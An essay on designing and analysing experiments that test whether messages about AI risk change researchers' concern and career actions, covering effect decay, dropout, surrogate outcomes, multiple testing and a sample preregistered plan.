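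Conversations with AI models have produced both the most durable effects and some that faded quickly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model argued with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, and had not detectably recovered 10 days or two months later. Effects on political views faded more in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), where 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

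In their 2025 *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. They estimated that about a third of the immediate change remained more than a month later. The estimate is based on how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up. In their simulations, this method detected persistence in 85% of scenarios, versus 41% when comparing the groups.

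The method can also find persistence where there is none. Suppose a conversation changes nobody's mind, but people answer a little carelessly, so that their answers on any two occasions correlate at $r$. The second answer will help to predict the third simply because both reflect the same stable opinion. Even after controlling for the first answer, the method will report a share retained of

$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

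or 47% if $r$ is 0.9. The simulations didn't include this kind of carelessness. Comparing the randomised groups avoids the problem, and when Lin and colleagues did so they got 26%, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI models with canvassers and debaters, has the longest follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again five to ten months later. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

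Simple exponential decay can't easily explain both this result and the one in *Science*. Losing around 60% in a month implies a half-life of 20 to 24 days, which would leave about 0.002 points after ten months instead of 1.9. The studies used different participants and models, but the gap between those two figures is very large. The effect also seems to keep fading after the first month, since the 14% left after ten months is well below the share left after one.

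| Source | Message | Participants | Delay | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television ads | Texas voters, about 1,000 polled a day | 1 week | None |
| Coppock and colleagues | Opinion pieces | 2,451 Mechanical Turk workers in the last wave | 10 and 30 days | About half both times |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI conversation on UK politics | UK adults | 1 month | 36–42% |
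| Lin and colleagues | AI conversation on presidential candidates | US voters, 84% of whom returned | Over a month | 26–34% |
| Costello and colleagues | AI conversation on a conspiracy theory | About 760 Americans at the start | 10 days and 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI conversation on UK policy | 2,782 UK adults, including those who talked to people | 5–10 months | 14% |

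None of these participants were AI researchers, and none of the messages were about AI risk. Field and Kestin and Soares took no later measurements. Gates contacted researchers again but had no control group.

A claim that an effect "persisted" should be checked against the margin of error. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable decay after 14 days among 400 people. The estimated effect was 0.187 points on the rating scale at both measurements, but the interval around the change runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with the effect having shrunk by nearly half.

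### Why the rates differ

Hill and colleagues attribute the differences to how people form opinions. Some people update their overall judgement as they read and remember that judgement even if they forget the reasons. Others form no judgement until a pollster asks for one, and rely on whatever comes to mind, which is often the last thing they heard. The second kind of opinion changes easily and soon changes back. In the advertising data, ads in races for governor and Congress had larger immediate effects than presidential ads, but half of the effect disappeared within a day or two. Voters probably knew and cared less about these races than about the presidential race.

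So a message about an unfamiliar subject can have a large effect that fades quickly. The same might happen with researchers who have never thought about AI risk, although they may think harder about a message than most voters do about a television ad. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment on urban growth in which most people's views had largely reverted after 21 days, but the views of those who most enjoyed thinking hard had not. If researchers resemble that group, the effect of an essay they have to work through may last longer than that of a vivid story. No experiment in the table tested this.

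In the *Science* experiments, talking to an AI model initially changed opinions 41–52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. But some of this advantage may not last. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook passage that corrected the same false beliefs. The dialogue worked better at first but had lost much of its lead two months later, when both still did better than the control. An experimenter who compares a call with an essay using only day 0 results could easily overestimate the call's lasting advantage.

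Repeating a message can sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. Hill and colleagues argue that short-lived effects last as long as the messages keep coming, as they do in a long election campaign. A weekly reading group might sustain an effect on a researcher in the same way. But people have to receive the repeated message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave Americans a chatbot that argued covertly about universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, 40% had never seen it mentioned. The average effect was 0.034 SD and showed no sign of growing from week to week, while a single openly persuasive conversation produced an effect of 0.36 SD. Occasional hints about AI safety in a newsletter might have as little effect as the covert chatbot.

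### Forgetting or vanishing politeness

If an effect falls from 0.30 SD to 0.15 SD in two weeks, the lost half may have been a demand effect rather than persuasion, because a demand effect that disappears produces the same steep drop as forgetting.

The advertising studies show that an effect can drop steeply even when people aren't answering out of politeness. The Texas pollsters never mentioned the ads, so voters couldn't tell which answer would help the researchers. Hill and colleagues found the same fast decay in real votes, which people don't cast to please a survey team. Per viewing, ads from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect on county results as ads from the previous six weeks.

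Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought researchers wanted. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't explain why the other 11 points faded.

To separate the two explanations, experimenters can vary how obvious the survey's connection with the message is. On day 14, a random half of each group could get a survey presented as a follow-up to the essay, and the other half the survey on several subjects described earlier, which participants are unlikely to connect with it. Suppose the effect is 0.20 SD in the first survey and 0.14 SD in the second. Forgetting can't explain the 0.06 SD difference, because everyone has had two weeks to forget, but politeness or the reminder of the essay could. Experimenters should also ask participants to restate the argument. If most still can, but their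 concern has returned to where it started, either the argument never convinced them or they have since found an answer to it.

Memory can also make an effect look more durable than it is. A participant who typed 10% on day 0 may remember the number and type it again on day 14. Coppock and colleagues guarded against this by giving a random half of their respondents a distracting task in the second wave. Another check is to omit the day 0 questions for a random fifth of each group. If the effect on day 14 is much smaller among those people, some of the others were probably repeating their earlier answers.

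Experimenters should add new questions to later waves, because repeating the same ones can make an effect seem to last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in three countries with a follow-up after one week. In the United States, an apparent lasting effect came entirely from people seeing the same questions twice, which helped every group equally.

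### Participants who don't come back

Some participants don't answer follow-up surveys, even when they are paid. In Coppock and colleagues' study, 84% of the paid Mechanical Turk workers answered after 10 days and 69% after 30. The study also tested the articles on about 2,200 unpaid journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals, and only 62% of them answered after 10 days. AI researchers are probably at least as busy as these professionals, so their response rate may be similarly low.

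The share retained is misleading if the two effects come from different people. If sceptics leave after day 0, the later effect may look larger because the remaining participants were easier to persuade. Experimenters should recalculate the day 0 effect using only the people who returned, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

A cautious approach is to assume that everyone missing from the follow-up went back to their original views. When Costello and colleagues did this for the 14% who were missing, the lasting effect was still large, at 12.7 points. When Lin and colleagues did it for 16%, their estimate of the share retained fell from 34% to 25%. The lasting effect could be even smaller than this assumption implies, because people who found an essay irritating may have become more sceptical than they were before.

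If the two groups return at different rates, experimenters can calculate Lee bounds, which show how far selective dropout could have distorted the result. Suppose 80% of the control group and 70% of the message group answer on day 90, and the effect among them is 0.15 SD. The control group has one-eighth too many respondents for a fair comparison. Experimenters remove the least concerned eighth of the control group's respondents and recalculate, then put them back and remove the most concerned eighth instead. If the answers follow a bell curve, each removal moves the control average by about 0.24 SD:

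$$\text{bounds} = 0.15 \pm 0.24 = -0.09 \text{ to } 0.39$$

With return rates of 80% and 78%, the bounds are 0.09 to 0.21. The method assumes that the message doesn't make some people more willing to return and others less willing. Keeping the difference in return rates small matters more here than a high overall rate, so both groups should get the same payments and the same number of reminders.

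### News that reaches the control group

A gap between the groups can shrink because the control group catches up. Suppose average concern is 50 out of 100 in the message group and 40 in the control group on day 0. A serious AI incident then dominates the news for a week, and on day 90 the averages are 51 and 48. The treatment effect has fallen from 10 points to 3, even though average concern rose in both groups.

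News can also disrupt comparisons between messages. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of research on how to talk to Americans about AI. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of an AI incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public, and Engagious rewrote the script. If the second script did better, the new wording, the news or both could explain it.

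Because assignment was random, the three-point gap on day 90 is still a fair estimate of the message's effect at that point, but it doesn't measure forgetting. For field-builders, the result would mean that the essay had mostly given researchers information they would soon have got from the news anyway.

Experimenters should publish each group's average at each survey wave as well as the gap between the groups. They can also enrol participants over about eight weeks, randomising people to the message or the control text as they join. When news breaks, some participants will be on day 3 and others on day 50. If the gap narrows for all of them on the same date, the news is probably responsible. If it narrows about 10 days after each person reads the message, whatever the date, participants are more likely forgetting the message or feeling less need to give polite answers.

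### Actions follow a different timetable

Concern can rise and fall, but nobody can un-submit an application. The share of participants who have ever applied can only stay level or grow, so the useful comparison is between the two groups' running totals. These invented figures show how many people in every hundred have applied to a fellowship, for two different messages:

| Time | Control | Message that redirects people | Message that brings applications forward |
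|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30, before any deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 120, after the first deadline | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Day 400, after the second deadline | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Both messages appear to have no effect on day 30 and to work equally well on day 120. As with career changes, only a check after day 120 can show which message added people.

The time between message and deadline also matters. In the floor model above, the effect on concern is about 0.24 SD three days after the message and 0.13 SD after a month. If concern influences the decision to apply, a message sent in the last week of an application round will prompt more applications than the same message sent when no deadline is near. Experimenters who always send it just before a deadline will overestimate its effect for field-builders who send it year-round.

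Someone who acts once after hearing a message may not act again. About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 bonus and the same chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The charity kept the money from the first round, but the conversations don't seem to have created regular donors. For AI safety, attending a reading group's sixth meeting is better evidence of lasting interest than signing up.

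Acting on a message can also sustain the change in opinion. An average effect of 0.13 SD on day 90 could mean that everyone is slightly more concerned. It could also mean that 13 out of 100 people joined a group, kept hearing the arguments and moved by a full SD, while the other 87 went back to their old views. Field-builders would probably prefer the second result.

### When to ask

Three waves of questions after the message, followed by checks of public and programme records, would suit most experiments on researchers:

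- Day 0, straight after the message. This gives the starting point for the share retained and allows comparison with the many studies that stopped there.
- Day 14. Most of the politeness and passing mood should have gone, since the effect of opinion pieces had levelled off by day 10.
- Day 90. This shows whether there is a floor, and by then many participants will have had a chance to act.
- After the next application round closes, and again after one year and three years. These checks use records only, so they depend much less on participants' willingness to answer, and they show whether the message added applicants or only hurried them.

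Experimenters who can run only one follow-up survey should keep the one on day 90 and drop the one on day 14, because whether the effect lasts matters more to field-builders than exactly how fast it fades at first. Those who want to know how close to a deadline to send a message need an extra survey around day 3, which they can give to a random half of the participants.

Surveying participants much more often would be a mistake, because each survey about catastrophe reminds the control group that some people expect one. After enough surveys, these reminders will amount to a risk message.

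## Choose the main outcome and write the plan down in advance

A study with three surveys and a year of programme records produces a dozen or more results, and one or two may well look encouraging even if the message did nothing. So experimenters should decide which result will count as success before they recruit anyone. Career changes are too rare to be the main outcome, so experimenters need to choose an earlier, more common one that they have reason to think predicts career changes.

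### A funnel with 1,000 researchers per group

In these invented figures, a message raises each of three successive actions by half:

| Action | Control | Message | Chance of detecting the difference | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs up for a reading group | 40 | 60 | 54% | 1,860 |
| Attends it | 20 | 30 | 30% | 3,820 |
| Applies for a fellowship | 2 | 3 | 7% | 39,000 |

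For sign-ups, the true difference of two percentage points is 2.05 standard errors, barely above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. Luck will push the measured difference below that threshold almost as often as above it, so the experiment has only a 54% chance of detecting the difference. Significant results will usually exaggerate the difference, averaging about 27 extra sign-ups per thousand when the true number is 20.

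Applications would not work as the main outcome here, because the 7% chance of detecting an effect on them is hardly better than the 5% chance of a false alarm from a message with no effect. Sign-ups are the only one of the three actions we can learn much about with 2,000 researchers, so we need to know whether a rise in sign-ups is good evidence of a rise in applications.

### Prentice's criterion

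Medical researchers have the same problem when they use tumour size to stand in for survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for when this is legitimate. An early outcome qualifies as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that once you know someone's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment they got tells you nothing more about the true one:

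$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome (applying), $S$ is the surrogate (signing up) and $W$ is the group. Prentice stated the condition for event rates at each moment of a trial, but the idea is the same. The surrogate must also help predict the true outcome.

The invented funnel meets the criterion if only people who sign up ever apply. In both groups, 5% of those who signed up applied (2 of 40 and 3 of 60). If the rate were 5% in the control group and 4% in the message group, sign-ups would no longer meet the criterion.

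A surrogate can be valid for one set of treatments and useless for another. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when doctors compare blood pressure drugs but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. Similarly, reading-group sign-ups might be a fair way to compare two essays about shutdown but a bad way to compare an essay with the offer of a free dinner, because some people would sign up just for the dinner.

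### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is good for the true outcome and still make the true outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in 2007, in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In the notation of *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), where ACE is the average causal effect and $T$ the treatment, it occurs when

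$$ACE(T \to S) > 0, \quad ACE(S \to Y) > 0, \quad \text{but} \quad ACE(T \to Y) < 0$$

The best-known case involves drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People with these heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, so suppressing them seemed bound to save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in which 755 heart attack survivors received one of two such drugs and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of death.

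Something similar could happen with an alarmist essay. Suppose that in a control group of 10,000 researchers, 400 sign up for a reading group and 20 apply for a fellowship. The essay raises sign-ups to 600, and the extra 200 people send in four applications. But six of the 20 who would have applied anyway decide that the field isn't serious, so applications fall to 18 even though sign-ups rise by half.

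The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging this danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. For an AI risk message, they become:

- Could the message discourage applications in some way that doesn't involve sign-ups? The alarmist essay did.
- Could something else explain why people who sign up tend to apply? Friends in AI safety might encourage both.
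- Could the message affect sign-ups among one set of people, while reading groups affect applications among another? An essay might attract professors to a group that leads only students to apply.

For most essays, the honest answer to the second question is "probably".

Experience from technology companies suggests that full reversals are rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools what 26 experts from online platforms and universities knew about predicting long-term effects from short experiments. Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

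But the exceptions should worry anyone tempted by a sensational subject line. When Facebook stopped penalizing clickbait and similar content for some users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both of those measures track how much people use a product. Signing up for a reading group and changing career are much less alike, so the first may be a weaker guide to the second.

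### The surrogate index

If no single early outcome captures the message's whole effect, several together may do better. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which first circulated as a working paper in 2019, combine early outcomes according to how well they predict the late one. The method needs two sets of people. The first is the experiment, in which we know who got the message and what they did soon afterwards. The second is an older set of records, which show what people did early on and how they ended up. From the older records, experimenters estimate the surrogate index, the average late outcome among people with given early outcomes $s$ and background $x$:

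$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

They then calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups:

$$\tau = E[\mu(S, X) \mid \text{message}] - E[\mu(S, X) \mid \text{control}]$$

In the funnel, suppose older records show that 5% of people who sign up go on to apply and that nobody else applies. The estimated effect is then (0.06 − 0.04) × 0.05 = 0.001, or one more application per 1,000 researchers. Its standard error is about 0.5 applications per 1,000, compared with 2.2 if experimenters count applications directly. But this precision depends on the 5% being right for the people in the experiment. The index also doesn't help if the experiment is too small to detect an effect on sign-ups, because an effect calculated entirely from sign-ups is no easier to distinguish from zero.

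Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a randomised trial of job training for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, nearly twice as large, so it was a poor estimate of the nine-year effect. The researchers used records from three other Californian sites to model how early employment, earnings and benefits predicted later employment. The resulting surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, but only 1.1 points when it was limited to the first quarter's data.

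The method therefore worked well once it had 18 months of data, much of it on the outcome it was predicting. Nobody has comparable data on AI researchers.

### People whom the message draws in

The surrogate index relies on three assumptions. The first is that the groups are comparable, which random assignment satisfies. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early outcomes together. The third, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that early outcomes predict late ones equally well in the experiment and in the older records.

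Surrogacy and comparability are both likely to fail here because the older records would come from organisations such as BlueDot and MATS, whose participants had mostly sought out AI safety for themselves. Someone who signs up after being paid to read an essay may be much less committed.

Suppose people who sign up unprompted apply at a rate of 5%, but the 20 who signed up because of the message apply at 2%. Those 20 would send in 0.4 applications on average instead of one, so the surrogate index would overstate the message's effect by a factor of 2.5. Experimenters would struggle to notice this, because the application rate among all 60 sign-ups in the message group would be 4%, and distinguishing that from 5% takes about 6,700 sign-ups per group. At the control group's sign-up rate, getting that many would require nearly 170,000 researchers, about nine times the number of addresses the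 2023 survey of AI researchers had.

An additional early outcome can reduce the error. In Athey and colleagues' example, clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product, and time spent on the website helps to identify them. In the funnel, if only four of the 20 extra people attend the reading group rather than ten, and 10% of attendees normally apply, a prediction based on attendance gives the correct 0.4 applications. Attendance is therefore a better main outcome than sign-ups if enough people attend. It would still mislead if attendees drawn in by the message applied less often than other attendees.

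The error could go in either direction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences between people, such as prior commitment, make surrogate estimates too high. But *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) checked the index against nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average. The paper suggests that missing surrogates may be part of the reason. For example, a researcher might read an essay and apply directly to MATS without joining a reading group, and the index would miss that application. Overestimation seems the greater danger for messages to strangers, because nearly all the available records are of volunteers.

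Records of people who responded to cold emails, as many of those Arkose called had, would be a better basis for the index. Following one experiment for several years would be better still. Sigerson and colleagues report that even a few long experiments are extremely useful for checking a surrogate, and that a surrogate tends to work only for experiments of the same kind. They also warn about people gaming the metric. Once an organisation judges its essays by attendance, someone will find a way to raise it that has nothing to do with safety careers.

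### Too many outcomes

Suppose a message has no effect on anything, and experimenters test ten unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one will look like a success or a harm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If a message has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chance is lower if the outcomes are correlated, but still above 5%. Even short polls can have this problem. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about perceived risk, confidence and the priority of reducing the risk, and reported all three. If they had picked only the outcome with the strongest result, the chance of a false alarm could have been as high as 14%.

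Choosing the best of several results also exaggerates the message's effect. With 300 people per group and ten unrelated ratings, the best result for a message that does nothing will average about 0.13 SD. Someone who read only the published abstract could easily mistake that for a modest success.

The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome and use it to judge whether the message worked. Testing two primary outcomes, each at a 2.5% significance level instead of 5%, requires about 21% more participants. In its guidelines for education research, NCEE (2008), a US government evaluation centre, asks researchers to state in the study protocol which analyses will test a claim and which are exploratory.

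Secondary outcomes need a correction for multiple tests if experimenters want to draw firm conclusions from them. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with three tests, each p-value must be below 1.67%. (A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect.) Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but detects more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 1.67%, the next with 2.5% and the last with 5%, stopping at the first one that is too large. If the p-values are 1.2%, 2.1% and 4.0%, all three pass Holm's method, but only the first passes Bonferroni.

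The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it suits long lists of exploratory outcomes. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of AI systems making clinical decisions, used Holm's method for its main hypotheses and Benjamini–Hochberg for secondary ones. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 94 tests.

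### When to average outcomes

A summary index reduces the number of tests by averaging several outcomes. Because the outcomes have different scales, experimenters first convert each to SDs:

$$I = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{Y_j - \text{control mean of } Y_j}{\text{control SD of } Y_j}$$

Averaging also cancels some of the noise. Suppose a message shifts answers to each of four questions about the same premise by 0.15 SD, and the answers correlate at 0.4. Detecting the shift takes about 700 people per group with one question, but about 380 with the average of all four.

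*Summary Index*, a technical note, quotes the economist Michael Anderson as saying that such an average should be used only when there is a reason, before anyone sees the data, to expect the outcomes to move in the same direction. Four questions about shutdown meet this condition, but a combination of concern and sign-ups doesn't. This is because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that the conversations that changed attitudes most didn't reliably produce the most signatures.

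The average can then hide the most important result. If a frightening essay raises concern by 0.20 SD and cuts sign-ups from 10% to 4%, which is also a change of 0.20 SD, the two effects cancel out and the index stays the same. An experimenter who reported only the index would conclude that the essay had no effect, even though it deterred six in every hundred researchers from signing up.

Experimenters can safely combine actions into one outcome when those actions substitute for one another. For example, they might count anyone who applies for a fellowship, offers to mentor or seeks a safety grant, which gives students and professors an equal chance to respond.

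### A sample plan

Preregistration means depositing the plan in a dated registry before collecting data. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) lists the primary outcomes, experimental design, randomisation method and sample size among the usual contents. It adds that a plan can specify which analysis will follow each possible result. Participants might search for the study, so experimenters should use a registry that lets them keep the plan private until the last survey.

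Experimenters can still depart from the plan if they say so. *How social media creators shape mass politics* analysed its donation measure separately and disclosed that the plan had been to include it in the index of political participation.

This invented plan is for a study of whether an essay on shutdown makes researchers more likely to engage with AI safety:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
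|---|---|
| Participants | 600 authors from machine learning conferences, one per lab, 300 in each group. The control group reads an equally long essay on an unrelated subject. |
| Baseline | A survey on ten issues in machine learning, two weeks before the essay |
| Primary outcome | Attends an online discussion for at least 30 minutes within 30 days of the essay, according to the host's log |
| Invitation to both groups, day 3 | "We are holding one-hour online discussions of open research problems in AI safety. If you would like to come, please choose a time." |
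| Smallest effect worth detecting | A rise in attendance from 20% to 30% |
| Secondary outcome 1, day 0 | "Suppose researchers build AI systems far more capable than people. How likely are those systems to resist being shut off?" (0–100%) |
| Secondary outcome 2, day 90 | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction before 2100?" (0–100%, decimals allowed) |
| Check for harm, day 14 | "Would you agree to review a conference paper on AI safety?" Experimenters also count complaints, requests for no further contact and, after a year, moves into frontier capabilities work. |
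| Records after one year | Applications to fellowships, to mentoring programmes and for safety grants, reported without a test |
| Analysis | Everyone stays in their assigned group, and anyone who doesn't attend counts as a no. Holm's method covers the two secondary outcomes. |

At $50 each, the 600 participants would cost $30,000. The plan has no question on policy because the essay isn't about policy and because every extra outcome makes a false positive more likely.

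The 20% attendance rate is a guess that a pilot should check. The smallest effect worth detecting should depend on the decision the study will inform. Here, the field-builder would send the essay to 1,000 more researchers only if it brought at least 100 additional people to a discussion. If 50 would be enough, the study needs about 1,090 people per group instead of 300.

### What to do with each result

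The plan should also state what a field-builder will do after each possible result, because someone who decides after seeing the results can easily find reasons to keep using a favourite essay.

| Attendance | Concern on day 90 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Send the essay with the invitation. Check the year's applications before expanding further. |
| Up | No change | Use the essay to recruit, but don't claim that it makes researchers more worried. |
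| No change | Up | Don't use the essay to recruit. Test it with a more specific offer, such as open problems in the reader's own subfield. |
| No change | No change | If belief in the shutdown premise rose, write about another premise. Otherwise, drop the essay. |
| Down | Up | Stop sending the essay, because it puts off people who would have come. |

If attendance rises but concern doesn't, the essay may have made safety research look more interesting or more respectable. Both groups got the same invitation, so the invitation alone can't explain the rise. For someone who wants more people in the field, this is a better result than a rise in concern that nobody acts on.

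A finding of "no change" should require a result that rules out any effect large enough to matter, not just a failure to detect one. If 20% of both groups attend, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 6 points, which rules out the ten-point rise that would justify sending the essay. If the rates are 20% and 24%, the interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the result is inconclusive and the field-builder should either run a larger study or decide based on cost.

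It's also possible that the participants hardly read the essay. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) checked for this kind of failure. Besides the texts it was comparing, the study gave some participants "Doomsday" articles about severe risks from AI, to test whether a single reading session could produce a detectable shift at all. A third group of that kind would add 300 researchers to the sample plan. The question on the shutdown premise is a check that doesn't require another group. If an essay about shutdown doesn't change participants' answers to that question, its argument probably didn't get across.

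The check for harm can override every row of the table. For example, the plan could require the 95% interval to rule out a fall of ten percentage points in willingness to review safety papers before the field-builder sends the essay to established researchers. If 240 people per group answer and 70% of the control group say yes, a harmless essay would pass only about two-thirds of the time. Some good essays would fail, but writing another essay is easier than winning back reviewers who have decided that safety research isn't serious.
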